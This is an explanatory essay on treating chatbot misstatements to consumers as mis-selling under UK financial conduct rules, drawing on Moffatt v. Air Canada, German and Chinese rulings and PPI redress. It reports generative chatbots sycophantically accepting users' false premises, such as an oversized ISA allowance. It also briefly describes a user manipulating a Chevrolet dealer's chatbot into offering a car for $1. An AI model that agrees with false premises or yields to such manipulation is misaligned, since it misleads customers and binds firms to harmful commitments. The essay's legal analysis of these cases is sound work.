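# Treating chatbot misstatements to consumers as mis-selling

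## What mis-selling is and how chatbots mislead

Mis-selling, a term from British retail finance, means selling or recommending a product through misleading information, or to someone it does not suit, in breach of a duty to the customer. Banks and insurers have paid billions of pounds in compensation for mis-selling by their staff. Many firms now use chatbots to answer customers' questions, and some of the answers are wrong.

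Suppose a woman is about to renew her home insurance. She will be abroad for ten weeks, so she asks the insurer's chatbot whether the policy covers a burst pipe while the house is empty. The chatbot replies that it does. She renews, a pipe bursts in the seventh week, and the insurer rejects her £8,000 claim because the policy excludes water damage once a home has been empty for 30 days.

The chatbot gave her a misstatement, meaning a false, misleading or materially incomplete answer. How people respond depends on what kind of wrong they think it is. If it is a software fault, the insurer repairs the system and perhaps argues with the supplier. A lawyer might see a careless statement, which courts treat as negligent misrepresentation, and ask whether the insurer took reasonable care. Someone who sees it as mis-selling will ask what the insurer owed this customer when it sold her the policy,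 and how many other customers got the same answer.

### What counts as mis-selling

The meaning of "mis-selling" is not fully settled, though the word has long been in use. In April 2003 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK regulator, wrote to trade and consumer bodies to clear up confusion about it, partly because insurers had become wary of covering independent financial advisers. In its note, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Advises Industry On Definition Of "Mis-Selling"* (2003), the FSA conceded that mis-selling was arguably not a regulatory concept and did not appear in its rulebook. The FSA wrote that people commonly used the word for an advised sale that broke the suitability rules or the duty to find out about the customer.

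Ten years later the FSA defined mis-selling much more broadly, as "a failure to deliver fair outcomes for consumers". The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016) quotes this definition, which covers misleading information as well as unsuitable products. Under the 2003 usage, the insurer did not mis-sell the policy to the woman with the burst pipe, because nobody advised her to buy it, but under the 2013 definition it probably did.

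The duties behind the term "mis-selling" are more clearly defined than the term itself. They belong to the conduct rules, which govern how financial firms treat their customers and are separate from the rules that keep firms solvent. Compliance departments often call the risk of harming customers by breaking the conduct rules "conduct risk". The FSA's 2003 note set out the principles that bear on mis-selling, three of which cover misleading information, unsuitable recommendations and unfair treatment.

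When it gives information, a firm must pay attention to what its customers need to know and communicate in a way that is "clear, fair and not misleading". It can breach this duty without recommending anything or saying anything false. *I think I've been mis-sold a financial product, what can I do?* (Hannah Downes, 2017), a guide for the consumer organisation Which?, counts unexplained risks and unmentioned charges as mis-selling. If the insurer's chatbot had replied only that the policy covers burst pipes, its answer would have been true of most houses on most days, but it would have misled this customer just as badly.

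A firm makes an unsuitable recommendation when it advises a customer, or makes a decision for her, in circumstances where she is entitled to rely on its judgement, and fails to take reasonable care that the result fits her knowledge, finances and objectives. This can happen even if every fact the firm gives her is correct. For example, a chatbot could describe a five-year savings bond accurately and then recommend it to someone who needs the money by spring. The test is whether the recommendation suited the customer at the time of the sale and whether the firm explained the risk. The FSA insisted that disappointing returns alone do not prove mis-selling.

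Fair treatment is the widest of these duties, because a firm can breach it without telling the customer anything about a product. If the insurer's staff read the chat logs, find that 400 customers received the same wrong answer about empty houses, and correct the chatbot without telling any of those customers, the insurer has treated them unfairly. It is less clear whether this is also mis-selling. An answer about how to make a claim, given months after the purchase, might break a conduct rule even though the firm was selling nothing at the time.

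### Who makes the rules and who pays

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA in April 2013, writes and enforces the conduct rules. It does not normally settle individual disputes. A customer complains first to the firm and then, if she is not satisfied with the reply, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for her to use. As the National Audit Office explains, an ombudsman's final decision binds both sides if the customer accepts it, and the usual remedy is to put her back in the financial position she was in before the mis-selling. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays when an authorised firm cannot, usually because it has stopped trading.

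An ombudsman has more freedom than a judge because the statutory test is what the ombudsman considers "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". The UK government reported concerns that this leaves too much discretion and too weak a link to the FCA's standards. In the government's *Financial Ombudsman Service reform to deliver fast and impartial complaint resolution*, ministers promised to adapt the test. The Financial Services and Markets Bill would do this and set a ten-year time limit on complaints, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising Redress Factsheet* (2026). The Bill was still pending in early November 2026 (Salem and Borley, *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*, 2026). If it passes, an insurer that can show it followed the relevant FCA rules will probably have a stronger defence before the Ombudsman than it does now, so exactly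 how far those rules cover chatbots will matter more.

This protection depends on the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that do not. According to Sheldon Mills's review for the FCA's board, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), a firm is inside the perimeter if it carries on a specified activity in relation to a specified product or investment, and does so "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury sets the perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes to it.

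The test is the same whatever technology a firm uses. An insurer that sells its own policies is inside the regulatory perimeter whether a clerk or a chatbot answers the question. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which were not built for one firm's products or for financial advice, can give answers that resemble advice while remaining outside the perimeter. In the survey of UK adults that Mills commissioned, only about two in five correctly identified the protection available when someone uses such a tool for financial advice.

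### How chatbots produce wrong answers

A service chatbot answers customers' questions about the products of the firm that runs it. These chatbots may work in several ways, and many combine them. The deploying firm is the business that offers the chatbot to customers, whoever built the software.

The oldest chatbots are scripted. Staff write the answers in advance, and the software uses menu buttons or keywords to match each question to one of them. A scripted chatbot cannot make up an answer, but it can pick the wrong one. Its typical fault is giving outdated answers long after the product has changed. Newer systems have the same weakness when they read old web pages. When Which? put 15 personal finance questions to five general-purpose tools in 2026, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews both quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

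A retrieval-based chatbot searches a store of documents, such as policy wordings and help pages, for the passage closest in wording or meaning to the question. That passage may be about another product or country. When Which? asked ChatGPT and Gemini about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, both gave 60 to 180 days as the period of medical history that insurers look back over, and ChatGPT cited American websites. UK insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years. A British traveller who relied on the shorter period could fail to declare a condition that her insurer expected to know about.

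Retrieval can also lose a condition. Developers commonly cut long documents into short pieces before searching them, so a benefit and its exclusion may end up in different pieces, and the customer may see only the benefit. Systems that summarise can drop a condition too. In tests in September 2025, Which? asked what rights a customer has when broadband runs slower than promised. Google's AI Overview and Meta AI both answered that the customer could leave any contract without penalty. Customers have that right only if their provider has signed up to a voluntary code from Ofcom, the telecoms regulator.

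Generative chatbots use a language model to build each reply piece by piece, choosing words that are likely to follow from the question and from any documents the firm has supplied. The sentences are fluent whether or not there is a fact behind them. A plausible answer that is false or invented is usually called a hallucination. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press article, describes invented answers that sound like company policy, which makes them dangerous because a customer cannot recognise them by their tone. Which? found that ChatGPT, when asked for the best savings rates on the market, came up with a product that did not exist.

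Generative systems also tend to accept users' assumptions. Training that rewards answers people like can push a model towards agreement, even when a question rests on a false premise. Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Individual Savings Account (ISA), a tax-free account whose limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure, and a saver who followed it could have broken the tax authority's rules. A bank clerk who gave the same answer would struggle to excuse it by pointing to the customer's mistake, since the duty to consider a customer's information needs matters most when the customer has something wrong.

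A generative model invents less when it retrieves sources, but it can still misread them. When asked one travel question, Copilot listed Which? as a source but gave advice that differed from the Which? page.

These tests show that each kind of error happens, but they are weaker evidence of how often, and they provide little evidence about an insurer's own chatbot working from approved documents. The testers were researchers with no money at stake, and the 2026 round used free versions of the tools. Google objected to Which? that 15 questions are too few to be representative, and OpenAI reported different results when it ran ChatGPT with search switched on. The accuracy scores in that round, 58% to 67%, are marks given by experts, not the share of correct answers. On actual harm, Mills reports that consumer advisers and advocacy groups described several cases of people making poor financial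 decisions based on inaccurate or incomplete AI-generated information, but he gives no count.

### Why treat a wrong answer as mis-selling

Treating chatbot misstatements as mis-selling is attractive partly because the duties already exist. A customer can complain that an insurer's message was unclear or misleading without waiting for Parliament to pass a statute on chatbots. The rule applies to what the firm communicated, so she need not explain how a language model produced the message.

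Redress for mis-selling can also reach people who never complained, whereas a claimant who sues over a careless statement recovers only for herself. A faulty chatbot can work like a bad sales script, repeating one error to everyone who asks the same thing, and financial regulators have long dealt with this kind of harm. The National Audit Office reports that firms paid £22.2 billion to more than 12 million customers over payment protection insurance between April 2011 and November 2015. The pending Bill would give the FCA stronger tools for handling mass redress, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27*.

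A generative chatbot is only partly comparable to a script, because its answers vary. Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal* put one question to ChatGPT on several occasions and got different information each time. An insurer whose chatbot behaved like that could not assume that everyone who asked about empty houses had received the wrong answer. It would have to read the logs. Chatbot conversations may at least be logged, whereas most customers have no record of a conversation at a bank counter.

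The main objection to treating chatbot misstatements as mis-selling is that regulators developed the rules for sales by people, inside a regulated relationship. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) bases this objection on the duty of care that a licensed adviser owes the client. The known causes of mis-selling also support it. *The scale and scope of financial mis-selling*, an academic survey, names underqualified advisers, commission bias, poor systems for collecting customer information and misleading advertising. Unlike an adviser paid on sales, a chatbot earns no commission. Mills also describes a framework "designed for human-intermediated financial services", although he concludes that it remains sound where AI supports human decisions and comes under more strain as systems begin to act for people.

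The objection's point about motive seems weak. Commission explains why so many salespeople misled their customers, but a firm's duty to communicate clearly does not depend on why it failed to do so, and the lack of a bonus does not leave the woman with the burst pipe any better off. The point about the missing relationship is harder to answer. Mis-selling requires a duty owed to the customer, and the financial conduct rules impose none outside the regulatory perimeter. If an airline's chatbot and a bank's chatbot gave the same wrong answer about a refund, only the bank's customer could take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

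## The Air Canada chatbot ruling

The best-known ruling on a chatbot misstatement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided on 14 February by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the chatbot's answer as a careless statement rather than as mis-selling, and ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger $812.02 (all sums in the case are in Canadian dollars). The decision sets out what a customer has to prove when there is no conduct rule or ombudsman to turn to.

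### A refund the airline did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the reply. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate on a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

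The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada stated that it did not consider bereavement requests after a passenger had completed the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee on the phone mentioned applying for the fare after the trip.

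Moffatt paid $794.98 for a one-way ticket to Toronto, flew on 12 November, and on 16 November paid $845.38 for a ticket home. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, the day before the return flight. Under the airline's wording, the trip was arguably not yet complete at that point, though the tribunal did not address this.

Weeks of emails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot, and a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative also pointed out the link to the correct page and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The decision does not mention other bereaved passengers who may have read the same reply, although a financial firm would have had to consider them.

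### The five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the words "negligent misrepresentation", but Rivers read the claim that way. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. The standard of proof was the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

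Rivers held in one sentence that selling a service to a consumer was enough to give Air Canada a duty of care. By this reasoning, a shop or an insurer would owe the same duty, whether or not it needed a licence to trade.

The falsity of the statement was hardly in doubt, since the reply contradicted the airline's own page and its representative had admitted as much.

Air Canada's main defence was that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". It did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website". Later accounts, including one by PYMNTS, often present his inference as something the airline said outright. Air Canada's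 recorded argument was broader in one respect, because it would also have freed the airline from responsibility for information from its human staff.

Even if the chatbot had been a separate person, the defence would probably have failed. Matthew Hoyle, an English barrister quoted by Enman-Beech (2024) in an email discussion of the case, argued that Air Canada gave the chatbot apparent authority to answer customers by putting it on its website. Under that doctrine, a business is bound by anyone it lets customers regard as speaking for it. The same would apply to a human agent in a live chat.

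Rivers said much less about why Air Canada was careless. He found that it "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". He added that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. These are good reasons to think Moffatt was entitled to believe the reply, but they do not identify anything Air Canada did carelessly when it built, tested or updated the chatbot.

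The same observations support Rivers's finding on reasonable reliance much better. Moffatt could not have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, which was consistent with Moffatt's questions before the trip and persistence in seeking a refund. The only remaining issue was the amount of the loss.

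Gaps in Air Canada's evidence decided several of these points. The airline relied on its tariff, the document containing its contract terms, but did not produce the relevant part, so Rivers rejected the contractual defence. It did not explain how the chatbot worked. It denied all of Moffatt's allegations in a standard form without offering its own figure for the bereavement fare. Rivers therefore drew an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted the $380 figure. He also refused to deduct a $200 coupon, because Moffatt denied accepting it and Air Canada had no evidence to the contrary.

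### The damages, recalculated

Rivers sought to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misrepresentation, which is also the usual aim of the Financial Ombudsman Service. He measured the loss as the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare. This is slightly hard to reconcile with his finding that Moffatt would not have flown at the full price, since without the misrepresentation Moffatt might not have travelled at all. The measure makes more sense if a correctly informed Moffatt would have asked for the reduced fare before leaving.

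Moffatt had treated the $380 as the whole cost of each flight. Rivers reasonably decided that taxes and airport charges were extra, but then made two $10 errors. He used $1,630.36 as the total for the tickets, which add up to $1,640.36. He also put the cost of the outward flight at $474.23, but a $380 fare with $62.12 in charges and $22.11 in tax comes to $464.23.

| Item | Tribunal's figure | Sum of the listed amounts |
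|---|---|---|
| Price paid for both tickets | $1,630.36 | $1,640.36 |
| Outward flight at the bereavement fare | $474.23 | $464.23 |
| Return flight at the bereavement fare | $505.25 | $505.25 |
| Both flights at the bereavement fare | $979.48 | $969.48 |
| Damages | $650.88 | $670.88 |

Both errors favoured Air Canada and left Moffatt short by $20, plus about a dollar of interest. Rivers had mistakenly changed Moffatt's figure of $880.36 to $870.36, although Moffatt had subtracted correctly. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the order to $812.02.

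### How much weight the ruling can bear

Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and lawyers soon pointed out the limits of this decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Kelvin Low replied that Rivers must still be right about responsibility: a business can use any technology it likes to make representations, but should expect to be liable if they are false.

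Barry Allan, another member of the list, wondered whether Air Canada had borrowed its argument from defamation cases in which courts held that Google was not responsible for automated search results. If so, nobody developed the comparison before the tribunal. Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought this was likely because an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal's general rule is that parties appear without lawyers.

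The most substantial criticism came from Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, who regretted that the decision gives so little explanation of why Air Canada was negligent. The airline might have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the reply was wrong but not careless. It might also have pointed to website terms disclaiming liability for errors. Sookman did not object to holding a company responsible for its software, which courts had done for decades. In one American case he cites, an insurer had to honour a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

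The chatbot in Moffatt's case probably did not use generative AI. According to an Air Canada spokesperson in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, the airline developed it before generative AI became available, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law firm McMillan suggests in *A Word of Caution* that it may have been a scripted chatbot with an inaccurate or outdated answer. If so, someone at Air Canada wrote the false sentence or failed to remove it, and could have checked it against the bereavement page in a minute. Carelessness is easy to infer from that, but harder to infer when a language model composes a sentence that nobody at the company has read.

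### Later rulings in Germany and China

No later decision appears to follow or distinguish Moffatt. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares Moffatt with a German judgment and notes that no American court seemed to have decided a similar case by June 2026. However, a 2025 California law already addresses part of the argument. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

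The German case involved a chatbot closer to current technology. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, ran an AI chatbot on its website. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot replied that they were, and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and two of the titles the chatbot gave them over three answers do not exist. A consumer association sued to stop the claims, and won in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on 12 May 2026.

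Aesthetify offered a much fuller defence than Air Canada. According to the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the association that sued, the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human decided any particular answer. It also said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own web pages and frequently asked questions, which contained no false claims about the two doctors. The judges still held that the answers were the company's own commercial acts. Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it, as it showed after the complaint by adding an instruction and a keyword filter that stopped the false answers.

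The judges thought Aesthetify would lose even if it were liable only for a lack of care. Anyone considering cosmetic surgery might ask about a doctor's qualifications, so the company should have foreseen the question and the risk of an invented answer, and it could easily have applied the remedy before launch. Rivers left out this reasoning, which is based on something the company should have done and would also apply to an insurer whose customers ask about empty houses.

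DLA Piper sees signs in the two cases that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for what their chatbots tell customers. That fits Hamm better than Moffatt. The German association sought an injunction under unfair-competition law and did not have to prove negligence or a customer's loss, whereas Rivers did find negligence, though he discussed it only briefly. The Hamm judgment may be overturned, as the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

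A Chinese court took a more forgiving view. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a generative AI application about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. According to Sixth Tone, when he produced proof of the error, the application offered to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued and lost. The court held that an AI cannot make legally binding promises and that the developer had not authorised the application to make any on its behalf. According to Song and Wang, the court found that the developer had taken reasonable care by using common accuracy measures and warning users about errors. They date the ruling to December 2025, while Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* dates it to January 2026 and notes that neither side appealed.

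The Hangzhou ruling does not really contradict the others, because the developer's tool answered questions on any subject, including a university unconnected to the developer. Air Canada and Aesthetify were answering questions about their own businesses while selling something, and each already had the correct information.

### What an English court would ask

English courts have not decided a case like Moffatt's. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group that explains how English private law applies to new technology. The UKJT published the final version in July 2026. The statement does not bind judges, though they are likely to consider it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

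Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that the UKJT's statement acknowledges there is no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a person. The UKJT still expects a result much like Moffatt's for a chatbot on a company's website. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a court would probably treat the chatbot's statements as the company's, because a business may represent that it has authorised the information on its site. Someone who merely passes on AI output, and presents it as such without knowing whether it is true, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

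An English customer could sue for negligent misstatement, the counterpart of the claim in Moffatt. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which discusses the draft statement, she would have to show that the firm assumed responsibility for the answer and that she reasonably relied on it. She would also have to show carelessness, which the UKJT would look for in decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than in the false sentence itself. This makes her claim harder than Moffatt's. The woman with the burst pipe has her chat log but not the test records, which the insurer holds. If those records show that the insurer took proper care, she bears the £8,000 loss herself, because without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", in the UKJT's words, quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

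She has a better claim under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967. In contract law, a misrepresentation is a false statement by one party, or its agent, that induces the other to enter into a contract (Young, 2026, *When chatbots mislead*). If the woman proves that the chatbot's answer induced her to renew and that she lost money as a result, section 2(1) requires the insurer to pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true, and did believe it, up to the time of the contract. Rivers reached a similar result without a statute when he found Air Canada careless after it had offered no evidence of care.

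Section 2(1) does not help a customer who receives a wrong answer after buying, for instance about how to make a claim, unless the answer leads her to enter into another contract. It also does not apply where consumers have a separate right to redress under the rules on unfair trading, as many airline passengers would. Those rights mostly do not cover regulated financial services, so an insurance customer would normally still rely on the 1967 Act.

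It is unclear how an insurer could prove that it believed a sentence its chatbot generated. A clerk who gives a wrong answer usually believes it, and a court can ask whether she had good grounds. But nobody at the insurer believed the chatbot's statement that the policy covered a house left empty for ten weeks. The staff who knew the policy believed the opposite, and nobody had seen the chatbot's answer. Read literally, section 2(1) would leave a firm with no defence to any false statement its chatbot composed, however carefully the firm had tested the system.

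A judge might avoid that result by asking whether the insurer reasonably believed that its chatbot answered questions of this kind correctly. The UKJT's focus on human decisions in negligence supports this approach. Testing would then matter a great deal. Suppose the insurer had put 500 questions about empty houses to the chatbot before launch. If all 500 answers were right, it would have a respectable case. If ten were wrong, it could say that any single answer was probably true, but it would also have known that the chatbot would mislead about one customer in fifty. That error rate makes it hard to say the insurer had reasonable grounds for believing any particular answer.

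An older case, *Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978), suggests that a judge would be strict about this. A barge owner's manager overstated how much the barges could carry. He had relied on a figure in Lloyd's Register, a respected source, but the correct, much lower figure was in the ship's documents, which the owner held. A majority of the Court of Appeal decided that the owner had not proved reasonable grounds for its belief. The insurer in the burst-pipe example would be in a similar position, since the 30-day exclusion is in its own policy.

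Warnings may not help as much as firms hope. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* advises organisations to tell users clearly that a chatbot is AI-powered and may be inaccurate. A prominent warning could persuade a judge that the firm never vouched for the chatbot's answer. But if the judge decides that the firm did make the statement, the firm has to prove that it believed the statement, and the warning makes this harder because it told customers the answer might be wrong.

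### When it is reasonable to believe a chatbot

Warnings are also relevant to reliance. Sookman asked National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI's advice "when you know they can be unreliable". That question did not arise for Moffatt, who was probably dealing with a scripted chatbot. In Hamm, Aesthetify argued similarly that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges disagreed, as they thought many people place particular trust in a computer's answer. They added that the company would hardly have installed the chatbot if its customers distrusted it. The judgment cites no survey to support this view of consumers, which may become less accurate as people grow used to AI errors.

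The stronger reason is that the company chose to offer the chatbot. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an American legal article, asks why a customer would think to fact-check a chatbot that the business itself provides. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that another German court applied similar reasoning to Google's AI search summaries in June 2026, rejecting the defence that users can check for themselves. English judges can take a middle course by reducing the damages of a claimant who was partly to blame. The UKJT thinks this is less likely to happen to a private individual than to a business.

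Relying on a chatbot's statement is sometimes plainly unreasonable. In December 2023 a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said and to describe each reply as a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Tahoe SUV for $1, and the chatbot agreed. He could not have claimed that the dealer misled him, since he had written the promise himself and knew that no dealer would sell at that price. He could not have enforced the offer under English contract law either, because a buyer cannot enforce an offer he knows is a mistake.

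A low price alone does not decide every such case. If an ordinary buyer had asked about discounts and the chatbot had offered $2,000 off, she would have had little reason to doubt it. The Hamm judges left open whether a firm is responsible for wrong answers that a user provokes with loaded questions. The user's honesty ought to matter here. A saver who asks a bank's chatbot how to invest a £25,000 ISA allowance also gives it a false premise, but does so in good faith.

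Cursor, which makes AI coding software, is an example at the other extreme. In April 2025 its AI support bot, called Sam, told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. There was no such policy. PYMNTS reports that the claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News before Cursor co-founder Michael Truell corrected it on Reddit and confirmed that customers could use several machines.

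Customers had good reason to believe Sam by almost any standard. Software companies impose limits like this, the answer came through Cursor's own support channel, and an old help page that did not mention the limit would be weak evidence against a policy the bot described as new. Even a customer who knew that Sam was software would have had no particular reason to doubt this answer.

The difficulty with a negligence claim is proving loss. A developer who bought a second subscription because of the chatbot's answer could claim its price, and one who cancelled and moved to a more expensive rival might claim the difference. But most people who read about the policy had probably spent nothing because of it, so they would have no claim, however careless Cursor had been.

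## Payment protection insurance and how redress is worked out

Lawsuits are poorly suited to an error like Cursor's, which reaches many customers and costs most of them little or nothing. British regulators have other ways to handle such errors, developed largely in response to the payment protection insurance (PPI) scandal. Reuters' *Loan insurance complaints in Britain jumped in late 2019* describes PPI as the country's costliest retail financial scandal.

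### What the banks sold

PPI covered a borrower's loan repayments if she could not make them, for example because she was too ill to work. Banks and other lenders sold it alongside loans, with or without advice, face to face, by phone and in writing. Customers paid either regular premiums or a single premium at the start, which the lender could add to the loan and charge interest on.

Many buyers could never have claimed on their policies, and some did not know they had one, according to New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011). In 2010 the FSA listed the sales flaws it considered serious, and a High Court judge, Ouseley (2011), summarised them in *British Bankers Association, R (on the application of) v The Financial Services*. Sellers had pressured customers, failed to make clear that the policy was optional, and left out important exclusions or the true cost. Some had recommended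 a policy without taking reasonable care to check that it suited the customer. Sellers had also failed to tell customers who paid a single premium that, if they repaid their loan early, their refund could be much smaller than they might expect for the unused years.

In the year to March 2009, the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 89% of the PPI complaints it received. Its chairman had already warned the FSA that the people complaining were "a tiny fraction of those who would be entitled to redress". He thought it wrong to leave a systemic problem to individual complaints, partly because less confident customers might not pursue them.

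The FCA has estimated that firms sold as many as 64 million policies. According to the FCA, customers made more than 32.4 million complaints, and firms paid redress in over 80% of those where the customer had held a policy. The FCA's *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation* puts total redress at £38.3 billion from January 2011 to December 2019. Counsel for the banks told Ouseley that the vast majority of claims were for no more than £1,000 to £2,000.

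The number of complaints depended heavily on publicity. The FCA set a deadline of 29 August 2019 for complaints and ran a two-year advertising campaign beforehand. Customers made 3.7 million complaints in the first ten months of the campaign and 8.9 million in the last fourteen. Most of them had bought their policies many years earlier, so low complaint numbers had never been good evidence that few people were harmed.

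### The 2011 ruling

In August 2010 the FSA told firms how to judge PPI complaints, and when to consider customers who had not complained. The British Bankers' Association (BBA) asked the High Court to declare this unlawful. The dispute was about the FSA's specific rules, on matters such as the written summary an insurance customer had to receive, and its Principles, which were eleven short, general duties, including those on clear communication and fair treatment. The FSA had used a statutory power to stop customers suing over a breach of the Principles alone.

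The BBA argued that a customer who could not sue over a breach of a Principle should not get compensation for it by complaining instead. It also argued that once the FSA had written specific rules for selling insurance, a firm that followed them had done everything required of it.

Ouseley rejected both of the BBA's arguments. He held that the bar on suing for a breach of the Principles left them in force for every other purpose. An ombudsman has to decide what is fair and reasonable, and Ouseley thought that doing so without considering the Principles would be a breach of statutory duty. He called the Principles "the ever present substrata to which the specific rules are added", so a firm always had to comply with the Principles as well as the specific rules.

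Ouseley's clearest example was the sales conversation. When a firm sold PPI orally, the specific rules required it to provide a written summary of the policy and tell the customer that it was important to read the summary. They did not cover what else the salesperson might say. The FSA thought that a salesperson who described the benefits also had to give a fair account of the limits, and the BBA objected that this added to the rules. Ouseley agreed that it did, but held that it was lawful because the Principles were there to cover what the rules had left out.

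Few specific rules mention chatbots, and a chatbot's answer is more like the sales conversation than the written summary. The insurer in the burst-pipe example probably sent its customer a correct document that included the 30-day exclusion, and may have followed every rule on its contents. Her complaint might have ended there on the BBA's view, but on Ouseley's the insurer is still responsible for what the chatbot told her. Counsel for the Ombudsman argued that a balanced document would probably not make up for an unbalanced conversation, and the same ought to be true when the conversation is with a chatbot.

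The FSA's handbook described the Principles as applying to "new or unforeseen situations", which covers a language model answering questions about insurance. Since 2023, the Consumer Duty has largely replaced the Principles on fair treatment and clear communication for retail customers. Its standards are also broad, and customers cannot sue over a breach of the Duty or the Principles.

The ruling does not let an ombudsman ignore the specific rules. Ouseley expected awards against firms that had followed them to be very infrequent, and held that an ombudsman who makes such an award must say so and give adequate reasons.

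The BBA lost on all grounds and did not appeal. Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) gives an estimated cost of £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion for the FSA's measures. Firms eventually paid about twelve times the higher figure, although they would have owed some of that redress anyway, and some was for later complaints about undisclosed commission.

### Routes to compensation

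A customer who loses money because of a chatbot's answer may be compensated in several ways, which differ greatly in what she has to prove.

| Route | Who starts it | What somebody has to show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the firm | The customer | She alleges a loss, distress or inconvenience, and the firm investigates | The firm judges its own conduct |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | The customer, after the firm's final reply or eight weeks | The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable | Awards have a ceiling |
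| Court claim under section 138D | The customer | She proves that the firm broke a rule she can sue on, and that this caused her loss | The broad principles do not count |
| Past-business review | The firm, often under pressure from the FCA | The firm finds a recurring problem and identifies the people it harmed | Much depends on the firm's diligence |
| Section 404 scheme | The FCA | The FCA finds widespread or regular failure, and losses a court would remedy | Firms and others can challenge it |

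Complaining to the firm requires the least from the woman with the burst pipe. Any expression of dissatisfaction that alleges a loss is enough, and the firm must then investigate it competently, diligently and impartially. She need only report what the chatbot told her, and the insurer has to look for the record of the conversation. Ouseley noted that firms should in practice judge complaints as an ombudsman would, since the customer can go to the ombudsman next.

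Redress depends on what the customer would have done if the firm had not misled her, so showing that it misled her is not enough. The FSA made this easier for PPI customers. If a sale was substantially flawed, the firm had to assume that the customer would not have bought the policy, unless there was evidence to the contrary. That presumption applies only to PPI, so a customer misled by a chatbot would normally have to explain what she would have done with the right answer.

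An ombudsman can accept evidence that a court would exclude, and can award compensation for distress or inconvenience even if a court would not. In the burst-pipe case, the ombudsman might ask whether the customer could have bought cover for an empty house. If such cover cost an extra £60, fair redress would be about £7,940, which is the £8,000 claim less the extra premium she would have paid. If no insurer offered it, the customer would have to show that she would have drained the pipes or asked a neighbour to check the house.

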